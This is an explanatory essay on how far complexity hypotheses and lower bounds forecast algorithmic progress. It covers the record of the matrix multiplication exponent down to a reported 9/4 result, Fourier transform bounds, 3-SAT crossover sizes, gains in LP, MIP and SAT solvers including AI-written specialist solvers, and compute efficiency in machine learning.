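### How good the hypotheses were as forecasts

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the field that studies these reductions. They argue that the hypotheses were meant to be tested and that the connections between problems hold whether the problems are hard or easy. Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose ETH, said that the research built around it won't disappear, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

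The reductions were useful even though the assumptions failed. Without them, Claude's algorithm would have been only a way to compute selected entries of a matrix product, with no obvious link to finding routes on road maps or solving knapsack problems. The reductions also correctly predicted which problems would get faster together, such as all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) and tree edit distance.

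The hypotheses failed as forecasts that nobody would find faster algorithms. Researchers had used them to explain why decades of work on a problem had produced no faster algorithm, and to identify the obstacle a faster one would have to overcome. That obstacle was real but much weaker than the long record of failure suggested. The identity behind the 3SUM algorithm had been available since 1981, and Chan and colleagues needed only simple subtraction and hashing, which researchers already knew well.

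The error was small in practice. Anyone who planned around *n*² steps for 3SUM in September 2026 was wrong by less than 2 per cent for a billion numbers, and for 3-SAT no real formula has become easier to solve. The old limits were good estimates of how fast programs will run next year. But they wrongly ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so they are useless as caps from now on. The 3SUM hypothesis limited all future speedups over the standard method to factors smaller than any power of *n*. Now the exponent is 1.9992, and no theorem for ordinary programs prevents it from falling to 1.

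Further reductions in the exponent are likely. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left slightly larger reductions out of their paper to keep it simple, and other people found improvements within days. These improvements don't show how far the exponent will fall.

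## Matrix multiplication, where the exact exponent is now known

Nobody knows how far the exponent for 3SUM will fall, but OpenAI settled that question for matrix multiplication in November 2026 by proving that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. By then researchers had been lowering the exponent for 57 years and had proved limits on several of their own methods, so we can check what a forecaster would have concluded from that evidence at each date.

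The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the product, so it needs *n*³ multiplications in total.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and another with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has the entries *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*, which take eight multiplications to compute directly. Strassen's identity from 1969 needs only seven:

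- P₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- P₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- P₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- P₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- P₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- P₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- P₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The four entries are P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, P₃ + P₅, P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. For example, P₃ + P₅ = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*. Strassen had reportedly set out to prove that eight multiplications were necessary (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Rybin notes in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* that seven is the minimum for matrices of this size.

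The formulas do not depend on *ae* being equal to *ea*, so they still work when the letters stand for matrices. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows, one can cut each into four blocks, multiply blocks seven times, and do each of those multiplications the same way. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers. Xataka gives the totals as 282,475,249 multiplications for Strassen's method and 1,073,741,824 for the school method. In general, Strassen's method takes *n*^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about *n*^2.807.

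The extra additions don't change the exponent. Each round has seven times as many tasks as the one before, but adding two blocks takes only a quarter as many steps. Most of the additions therefore happen in the last few rounds, and the total number of additions stays within a constant factor of the number of multiplications.

The same reasoning works for other block sizes. If a fixed set of formulas multiplies *v*-by-*v* matrices with *r* multiplications, applying the formulas recursively gives the exponent log *r*/log *v*. In 1978 Victor Pan showed how to multiply 70-by-70 matrices with 143,640 multiplications instead of 343,000, which gives an exponent of 2.795. The 48 multiplications that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found for 4-by-4 matrices give 2.792.

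### The record from 1969 to 2024

| Year | Exponent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1978 | 2.795 | Formulas for larger blocks |
| 1979 | 2.780 | Formulas with a vanishing error |
| 1981 | 2.496 | Several matrix products at once |
| 1986 | 2.479 | The laser method |
| 1987 | 2.376 | A better starting point for the laser method |
| 2010 | 2.374 | Finer analysis |
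| 2011 | 2.373 | Finer analysis |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | Finer analysis |
| 2023 | 2.37187 | A new kind of analysis |
| 2024 | 2.37134 | Further work on the new analysis |

The big drop around 1980 came from two ideas. Dario Bini and colleagues allowed formulas that contain a small number *ε* and give the right answer plus an error proportional to *ε*. Combining the results for several values of *ε* cancels the error without affecting the exponent. Arnold Schönhage then found formulas that compute two unrelated matrix products together more cheaply than separately. One of them, which Claude later used for 3SUM, needs 10 multiplications for two products that take 9 and 4 by the school method. Schönhage proved that the exponent *ω* must then satisfy

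9^(*ω*/3) + 4^(*ω*/3) ≤ 10,

so *ω* is at most about 2.59. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, call this kind of inequality the basic method behind every upper bound on the exponent.

Suppose a forecaster drew a straight line through the record and asked when the exponent would reach 2.25:

| Forecast made in | Using the trend since | Exponent reaches 2.25 in |
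|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1969 | about 2400 |
| 1981 | 1969 | 1990 |
| 1987 | 1969 | 1992 |
| 2010 | 1987 | about 3600 |
| 2024 | 1987 | about 3100 |

The exponent reached 2.25 in 2026, so these dates are all wrong by decades or centuries. A straight line also doesn't level off at 2.25 but continues below 2, which is impossible because the product matrix has *n*² entries.

A curve that levels off does predict a final value. If the gain in each 12-year period is a fixed fraction of the gain in the one before, the records of 1969, 1981 and 1993 lead to a limit of 2.30. The same calculation done in 2005 gives 2.376, because the record had not moved since 1987, and done in 2024 it gives 2.369. The oldest forecast was the closest to the true value, so more data made the forecast worse. By 2024 the record seemed to have nearly converged, but it was still 0.12 above the true exponent.

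### Limits on the laser method

From 1987 until September 2026, every record came from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. It starts from a small computation that needs few multiplications and combines several matrix products that share some of their inputs and outputs. Nesting this computation inside itself many times produces many overlapping matrix products. Setting some of the variables to zero removes some of these products so that the rest no longer overlap. Schönhage's inequality then uses the remaining products to give an upper bound on the exponent.

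In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found an especially good starting computation. Later researchers kept it and analysed the nesting more carefully. Aaronson reported at the time that Andrew Stothers had reached an exponent of 2.374 this way, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams 2.373. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refined the method in 2020, but lowered the exponent by only about 0.000004. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that saves 0.004 per cent of the multiplications, ignoring constants.

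In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that analysing ever deeper nestings of the Coppersmith–Winograd computation in the usual way could not bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that a broad group of extensions could not bring it below 2.3078. In 2018 Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that much more general methods could not bring the exponent down to 2 from the same starting point. In response, Lipton asked in *Limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) whether the record at the time, 2.3728639, could be the best possible. Alman later put the limit for the general methods at 2.168.

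The reason for such limits is that converting one computation into another can lose something. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, describe a general version, which works as follows:

1. Suppose the starting computation costs *r* multiplications, but one can recover only *q* independent multiplications from it.
2. An *n*-by-*n* matrix product contains about *n*² independent multiplications. To produce it, one must nest the starting computation *m* times, where *q*^*m* is at least *n*².
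3. The nested computation costs *r*^*m* multiplications, so the exponent it gives is at least 2 log *r*/log *q*.

If *q* is smaller than *r*, this is greater than 2, however cleverly one uses the starting computation.

The limit of 2.3725 was a good forecast of how far the existing analysis could go. The record stood at 2.37286 in 2015, so that analysis could lower it by at most 0.0004, and for several years researchers lowered it by only a hundredth of that. Then Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got below the limit, reaching 2.371866, according to Root.cz's *Rychlejší násobení matic, výhoda pro AI*. They kept some of the products that earlier analyses had thrown away, so the theorem didn't apply to their work. Le Gall, who had helped prove the limit, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the technique was unexpected.

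The wider limits were less useful as forecasts. Nobody came close to 2.3078 with the Coppersmith–Winograd computation, and the limit of 2.168 turned out to be lower than any algorithm can reach. Together, the theorems gave good reason to think that a large improvement would need a different starting point, but they didn't show whether a better one existed or how much it would lower the exponent.

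### How polynomials brought the exponent to 9/4

OpenAI's model found a better starting point in polynomial multiplication. It reached an exponent of 2.258 in a manuscript dated 24 September 2026 and 9/4 in another dated 2 October.

Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² multiplications by the school method. Evaluating both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiplying the values at each point, and working out the product from the results takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, or 1,999 when *a* is 1,000. The polynomial product can be converted back into at least *a* independent multiplications, so little is lost. The general limit on conversions is then 2 log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*, or about 2.20 for *a* = 1,000 and 2.10 for a million. This limit approaches 2 as *a* grows, so it doesn't rule out reaching an exponent of 2 with this method.

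Amanov and colleagues explain how to get from polynomials to matrices:

1. Multiplying a polynomial by a single number is the same as multiplying a list of numbers by that number, which is the simplest kind of matrix product. The aim is to break long polynomial products into many of these.
2. One product of *f* with a long polynomial can do the work of three shorter products. Two short polynomials go at the two ends of the long one, so their products with *f* don't overlap. This leaves a gap in the middle of the result. A third product fits into the gap, multiplied by a small *ε* so that it hardly disturbs the others.
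3. Two products of *f* with polynomials of length *b* can be exchanged for one of length *b* + 1 and one of length *b* − 1. Repeating this makes some polynomials long enough for step 2 and others short enough for step 1.
4. All these products share the factor *f*. A further use of polynomial multiplication separates them into independent products, and combining versions with the roles of the two inputs and the output exchanged gives square matrices.

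Even when *f* has only two coefficients, this gives an exponent of 2.695, which is lower than Strassen's. Amanov and colleagues also apply part of the method to a computation that Strassen had studied and get 2.3212, already lower than any exponent from the laser method.

Longer polynomials bring the exponent closer to 9/4, but only slowly. In the version that Vrana and Zuiddam give, multiplying matrices with *a*⁸ rows costs about (2*a* − 1)¹⁸ multiplications. The exponent is then at most

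(9/4) · log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*.

This falls below 2.371 only when *a* is more than about 380,000, and matrices with *a*⁸ rows then have more than 10⁴⁴ of them.

OpenAI's proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not give one (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). Within a month, Pass (2026) constructed an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Like Strassen's, it repeats a fixed set of formulas, and it uses only whole-number arithmetic on whole-number matrices, but its constants are enormous. OpenAI had proved the result for complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives another proof.

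The method also speeds up products of long, thin matrices. For example, multiplying a 1,000,000 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 1,000,000 matrix gives a product with a trillion entries. Ignoring constants and factors smaller than any power of *n*, computing that product now takes no more steps than writing it down. The laser method had guaranteed this only when the first matrix had at most about 85 columns.

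### A limit on the new method

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these steps can give an exponent below 9/4. Their argument uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, which can be thought of as assigning a value to every computation. A set of *r* independent multiplications has value *r*. Values add when computations run side by side and multiply when one is nested inside another. No permitted conversion can increase the value.

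Amanov and colleagues found a measure that obeys all these rules for the steps above and gives *n*-by-*n* matrix multiplication a value of *n*^(9/4). Anyone who uses only those steps must therefore start with at least *n*^(9/4) multiplications. The team didn't know whether the measure could be made consistent with every other possible conversion. If it could, they noted, the exponent would be exactly 9/4.

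This limit on a method turned out to equal the limit on the problem, but in October nobody could distinguish it from the limits on the laser method, which researchers had got around. On 2 November Vrana and Zuiddam were still describing a possible route to an exponent below 9/4, and noted that every spectral point (a consistent way of assigning values to tensors) constructed so far was compatible with an exponent of 2. Strassen had proved that the highest value any spectral point gives matrix multiplication determines the true exponent, so proving a lower bound above 2 required a spectral point that nobody had yet found.

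### Why no algorithm can go below 9/4

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is at least 9/4. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had been working on it since the October release, according to Kasanmascheff. The proof relates matrix multiplication to checking a list for duplicates:

1. Take a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to find repeats. Count its junctions and the wires between them, allowing each junction to handle at most three bits.
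2. Suppose the exponent of matrix multiplication were below 9/4. This would provide algebraic formulas for merging many such networks, each with its own list, into one smaller network. The lists would share table lookups, and the wires would meet at fewer junctions.
3. Repeat the merging. The total number of junctions and wires keeps falling relative to the number of lists.
4. Eventually it falls below the minimum that any such network needs, which is the limit on checking for duplicates that Williams and Zamir noticed in the paper. This is a contradiction, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

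Kasanmascheff reports that Aaronson was less surprised by the value of 2.25 than by a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all. The theorem contradicts a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed that the exponent is exactly 2.

The asymptotic rank conjecture is also false, since it would have implied an exponent of 2. Researchers had used it to derive faster algorithms for other problems, such as covering a set with the fewest possible of some given subsets. Those speedups were conditional on the conjecture, so they have now lost their support, as the conditional limits did in October.

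### What the theorem counts

The lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up, holds over any field and for every *n* ≥ 2. It applies to arithmetic circuits that treat the matrix entries as variables. A multiplication counts only if both values depend on the input, and a division only if the divisor does, so multiplying by a constant does not count.

This bound for each size follows from the bound on the exponent. Formulas that multiply *v*-by-*v* matrices with *r* multiplications give an exponent of log *r*/log *v*, so if *r* were less than *v*^(9/4), the exponent would be less than 9/4. The bound includes a factor of ½ because a circuit may multiply sums that mix entries of both matrices, and converting such a circuit into formulas that also work on blocks can double the number of multiplications.

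The bound is weak for small matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices it gives three multiplications, but the minimum is seven. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices it gives about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of the number Strassen's method uses.

The exponent is also slightly less precise than a step count, because Alman and Li (2026) define it to allow the running time an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*. Algorithms exist for every exponent above 9/4 and for none below it, but the two proofs don't settle whether some algorithm takes only a constant times *n*^(9/4) multiplications.

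Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI's Lean proof of the exponent covers circuits with division, whereas Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* describes a proof for circuits without division. Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such circuits without changing the exponent. Three proof checkers accepted the version without division in an audit that Carlos Toledo organised. The Lean proof does not include the separate bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 for each size.

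### What was left to gain

For matrices with 10,000 rows, the exponents correspond to the following numbers of multiplications if all constants are 1:

| Exponent | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.807 (Strassen) | 170 billion |
| 2.371 (record in 2024) | 3.1 billion |
| 2.25 (the true exponent) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the old lower bound) | 100 million |

Before October 2026, the known bounds allowed a further speedup of about 30-fold at this size, but only about threefold was possible. OpenAI's October proof showed that algorithms with the growth rate needed for that threefold speedup exist. For matrices with a million rows, the bounds had allowed about 170-fold, but only about fivefold was possible.

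A forecaster who used the gap to estimate future progress would have been too optimistic, while one who extrapolated the trend since 1987 would have expected almost no progress. For matrices with 10,000 rows, all the improvements from 1987 to 2024 together reduced the number of multiplications by about 4 per cent.

### The Fourier transform

On 24 November OpenAI also released its bounds for the Fourier transform, which turns *N* samples of a signal into *N* frequency values, each a weighted sum of all the samples. Calculating every sum separately takes about *N*² steps. The method that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the results in about *N* steps. Repeating the split on each half gives log₂ *N* levels of about *N* steps each, or about *N* log *N* steps in total.

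For decades researchers improved only the constant factor in the cost of the fast Fourier transform. In a manuscript dated 25 September 2026, OpenAI's model lowered the power of log *N* to just below 1, and other people then competed to lower it further. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, brought it to 0.9969798341, about 0.000000006 below the previous result. They also calculated that the limit for their circuit matched this result to nine decimal places, so the circuit could not lower the power much further. For a million samples, the total saving since Cooley and Tukey was then about 1 per cent, ignoring constants.

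OpenAI's November construction brought the power arbitrarily close to ½. It shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation, and then corrects the errors to give an exact result. As with the laser method, people had been refining a construction that had little room left for improvement when a different one overtook it, though this time it took two months instead of decades.

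The lower bound, a constant times *N*√log *N*, counts weighted additions. Counting only multiplications of two input-dependent values, as in the matrix theorem, would be pointless here, because the transform needs none. Kasanmascheff outlines the proof:

1. Suppose a circuit had fewer gates than the bound. Separate its paths from input to output into short ones and long ones.
2. The short paths connect each output to only a few inputs.
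3. The long paths contribute a correction that depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.
4. The weights of the Fourier transform can't be written as the sum of two such parts, so no such circuit exists.

The bound still holds on average when a circuit transforms many independent signals and shares work between them. OpenAI checked both Fourier bounds in Lean, for single signals and for batches. Nobody yet knows whether a circuit can reach *N*√log *N* up to a constant factor.

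## Speedups that a limit on growth does not forbid

OpenAI's theorem fixes the exponent of matrix multiplication, but programs that multiply matrices can still get faster. A growth rate leaves out constant factors. If the best known algorithm for a problem takes 100*n*² steps, and no algorithm's step count can grow more slowly than *n*², someone may still find one that takes 5*n*² steps, a twentieth as many at every size. Steps also take different amounts of time. A processor can often do a hundred or more additions while it waits for one number from main memory, so reordering a program's steps may make it faster even if the number of steps stays the same.

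Users can also get speedups by solving a slightly different problem from the one in the theorem. A worst-case bound concerns the hardest inputs, and most users have easier ones. They may accept an approximate answer or a small chance of error, or need to answer only a simpler question.

### Faster matrix programs

In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system's method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's identity twice.

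AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a short routine that runs very often, used in training Google's Gemini models. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster without changing the exponent. Gemini's training time fell by only 1 per cent, so the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

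Other gains had nothing to do with growth rates either. AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, another routine in language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster by changing low-level instructions that compilers had already optimised. A new scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger used the system to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster.

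### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for variables to minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to limits on other weighted sums. In an integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, and this makes the problem NP-hard. Companies sell solvers for both in numbered versions, so researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer.

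Robert Bixby and colleagues measured speedups in the solver CPLEX. For linear programs, they found that better algorithms and faster machines had each contributed about a factor of 1,000, so a model that had taken a year to solve a decade earlier took less than 30 seconds. For 758 integer programs, the 2002 version was on average 12 times faster than the 1997 version. On problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours, it was 528 times faster.

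For longer periods, *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a 580,000-fold speedup for integer programming between 1991 and 2013, not counting hardware, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a 780,000-fold speedup up to 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the trend as a doubling every 13 months for 21 years, and notes that it looks so smooth partly because it is averaged over 1,892 problems.

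The measured speedup depends heavily on how researchers measure it. A doubling every 13 months would give a factor of about 28,000 between 1991 and 2007, but Andrea Lodi ran the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of 68. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which hides much of the gain on problems that the old version couldn't finish.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) handled this by separating the problems that old solvers could finish from those they couldn't. They ran three solvers from around 2001 and five from around 2020 on a modern computer with a 24-hour limit, and took the fastest from each group for each problem. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running the same old code on an old and a new machine.

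| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems that both generations solved | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Average speedup from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Average speedup from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined speedup | 180 | 1,000 |

The factor of 50 leaves out the most important gain. In one collection of 240 integer programs, the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on 149 that the old ones couldn't solve within a day. Koch and colleagues didn't combine these results into a single speedup because it would depend on the time limit and the penalty for failure. Different choices gave speedups from 37 to more than 8,000. The researchers also warn that companies tune their solvers on these public test problems, which favours the newer versions.

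Solvers for linear programs got better at simplifying a problem before solving it and at skipping the zeros that fill most constraint tables. Little of the progress on linear programs came from new theory. Having enough memory also helped. In 2009, one very large linear program took 139 days on a computer that had to keep part of the data on disk. About ten years later, a machine with 88 cores and enough memory solved it in 16.5 hours.

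For integer programs, the main gain came from searching fewer cases. A solver first solves the problem without requiring whole numbers. If the answer is 3.4 lorries, it splits the problem into one case with at most three and another with at least four, then treats each case the same way. On a test problem called bell5, the old solvers searched 687,056 cases and the new ones searched 915.

A solver can avoid checking some cases by adding a cutting plane, an extra constraint that excludes fractional answers like 3.4 lorries but no whole-number solution. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one solver version that introduced several kinds of cutting planes was almost ten times faster than the version before. Some of these were Gomory cuts, which dated from the 1950s. Bixby labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" in his chart of solver progress. A forecaster could have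 looked for such unused ideas, but no lower bound would have helped to find them.

### Old SAT solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, asked whether better software or better hardware had done more to improve satisfiability solving. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number of formulas solved, with the range in brackets.

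| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The two combinations tie at 124 if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers could solve.

The gains from software and hardware also reinforced each other. Starting from 53 solved formulas, new software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. Adding separate forecasts for the two would have missed about half of the progress. Of the three new solvers, the one that did best on the 2019 computer solved the fewest formulas on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design was tuned to modern machines.

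Over a similar period, the best worst-case bounds for 3-SAT barely improved. For formulas with exactly one solution, the base of the best proved running time fell from about 1.308 in 1998 to 1.307 in 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Practical solvers improved by learning from contradictions. When a set of choices leads to one, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a condition that excludes that combination. This can remove large parts of the search on formulas from real applications, which have much more regular structure than random ones.

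### Solvers for one family of formulas

AI coding agents can now exploit such structure cheaply. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas. Each family came from a single source, such as a program checker or a type of puzzle. The model could time its attempts on 80 per cent of the formulas, and the researchers tested the finished solvers on the rest.

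They compared each specialist with the fastest of four past competition winners on that family. The specialists were on average 12 times faster, or five times faster when the time includes checking the answers. In 14 per cent of families, the specialists were at least 100 times faster even with checking. On average, a specialist cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. A general solver built from more than a hundred of them won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

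Many of the specialised solvers recover the original problem from the formula. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the board has too few rows. Others can use algebra to handle conditions that require an odd or even number of variables to be true. Solvers that learn from contradictions can need exponentially long proofs for such conditions, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, handles them in polynomial time.

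*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reported that AI agents, starting from five 2024 solvers, produced general solvers that beat the winners of the 2025 competition. Nobody has to trust the AI-written code, because a separate program can check each solution, or each proof that no solution exists.

### Accuracy, chance and the question asked

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear or integer programming solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), which work best on dense blocks of numbers. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear programming solver for GPUs that approaches the answer gradually, so the user can choose when to stop. One version solved 381 of 383 problems with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, taking 5.2 seconds on average, and 372 when the tolerance was tightened to 10⁻⁸, which raised the average to 13.3 seconds.

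An integer programming solver often has to solve many nearly identical linear programs. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to solve them together on a GPU, replacing many matrix-vector products with a product of two matrices. Whether this beats the usual method depends on the size of the problems and the computers available.

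Random choices and the exact question asked can greatly change the number of steps needed for satisfiability problems. According to the figures that Majdoddin uses for comparison, the best older algorithm for 3-SAT takes 2^(0.4092*n*) steps without random choices and 2^(0.3865*n*) with them. For 1,000 variables, random choices reduce the step count by a factor of about 7 million, ignoring smaller factors. Counting all the solutions takes 2^(0.711*n*) steps. With 100 variables, finding out whether a solution exists therefore takes about a billion times fewer steps than counting them all, even without random choices.

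### When a better growth rate gives no gain

The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm proved to solve linear programs in polynomial time. Despite serious attempts, nobody has made it work well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*. Commercial solvers still use the older simplex method, although its standard versions take exponential time on some specially built problems.

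An algorithm with a better growth rate becomes faster only above its crossover size. Suppose one algorithm takes *an*^*α* steps and another takes *bn*^*β*, where *α* is less than *β*. Setting the two equal gives the crossover size

*n* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/(*β* − *α*)).

When the exponents are close, the power 1/(*β* − *α*) is large, so a modest difference in the constants can put the crossover at an impractically large input size. For the 48-multiplication method and Strassen's, the power is about 67.

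*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of additions in the 48-multiplication method. The table gives this method's crossover with Winograd's version of Strassen's method, calculated from the paper's constants. In the last row, both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, and the calculation leaves out this conversion.

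| Version of the 48-multiplication method | Its constant | Constant for Strassen–Winograd | Crossover, in rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 10.84 | 6 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| October 2026 | 7.38 | 6 | 1 million |
| October 2026, with conversion | 5.67 | 5 | 4,500 |

These sizes are very sensitive to the constants. A tuned version of Strassen–Winograd has a constant of 5.73 instead of 6, which raises the crossover in the table's middle row from 1 million to 24 million matrix rows. Even at ten times the crossover size, the new method saves only about 3 per cent of the arithmetic.

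### The crossover size for 3-SAT

The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT have far larger crossover sizes. OpenAI's paper gave no constant for the exponent of its running time, so Dias and Lima calculated the crossover size for different values. With a constant of 2, the general bound beats trying every assignment once a formula has about 10³² variables. With a constant of 3, the formula needs about 10¹²⁶ variables, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

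They then worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable. The proof guarantees a gain only if the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best older algorithms rather than with exhaustive search. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, improvements to the method and a more careful count cut the crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is still about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

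Better constants can't bring the general figure down to a practical size. Majdoddin proved this for grid algorithms, a broad family that includes Anthropic's and merges nodes by the rows or columns of a grid. The argument, which leaves out lower-order terms, runs as follows:

1. The translation from 3-SAT produces a network with about 1,270 shared bits for each variable in the formula.
2. The older algorithm takes 2^(0.4092*n*) steps. To beat it, a grid algorithm must add less than 0.4092/1,270, or about 0.00032, to the exponent for each shared bit.
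3. On a network with *K* nodes, every grid algorithm adds at least 1/log₂ *K* per shared bit. So log₂ *K* must be more than about 3,100.
4. The number of nodes can be at most about the square root of the number of variables. The formula therefore needs at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The figure of 1,270 is an estimate, and a more efficient translation would lower the limit. The proof doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm or methods that merge nodes in other ways. If the resources needed per shared bit fell like a small power of *K*, such as *K*^(−0.1), the crossover could drop to 2²³⁴ variables or fewer, but nobody has found such a method.

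No grid algorithm that uses this translation, however well tuned, will speed up general 3-SAT on any formula a computer can store. For someone who runs SAT solvers, that forecast is more useful than the refutation of ETH.

### Applying a theorem to a real program

Suppose a haulage company wants to know how much faster its scheduling program will run in ten years. A theorem could help only if it applied to the company's input size, the kind of schedules it needs, and the accuracy it wants. The company might have 500 lorries, need schedules much like last year's, and accept a plan that costs 1 per cent more than the best one. The NP-hardness of integer programming doesn't cap the speedup in that case, even if P ≠ NP, because it doesn't give a number of steps for 500 lorries and it concerns exact answers on the hardest inputs.

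The record of solver progress is better evidence, though it gives a wide range. Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold speedup over 20 years, which is about sevenfold in ten years. The older trend of doubling every 13 months would give about 600-fold in ten years. Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helped a smaller share of problems, which favours the lower figure, but they wrote before AI agents could produce a specialised solver for $37. The company could narrow the range by having an agent write a solver for last year's schedules and timing it on this year's.

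## Machine learning, where the task has no exact definition

A lower bound needs a rule that determines which outputs are correct for each input, and "train a capable model" doesn't supply one. A haulage company can at least write down which schedules are valid and what each one costs. Developers of language models can't define their goal that way, because they want a model that answers questions, writes programs and copes with requests nobody has made yet. They judge the model by its scores on samples of text and test questions.

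Researchers can substitute an exact problem, such as finding the weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that best fit a set of examples. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. But developers don't need a perfect fit, and they can change the network and the examples.

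Fixing a target score doesn't help either, because reaching 90 per cent on one particular test is a single instance, and a program can store its answer. Once someone has trained a model that reaches the score, a program containing the model's weights can print them in about as many steps as there are weights. Developers do something similar when they distil a large model, which means training a small one on its outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

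Models also reach the top of each benchmark quickly, and researchers then replace it with a harder one, so few benchmarks have scores that span more than a few years.

### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

Researchers choose a score and compare how much computation different training methods need to reach it, instead of proving limits. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The 2020 study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its score and found that by 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the computation. For language models, the usual score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it hasn't seen.

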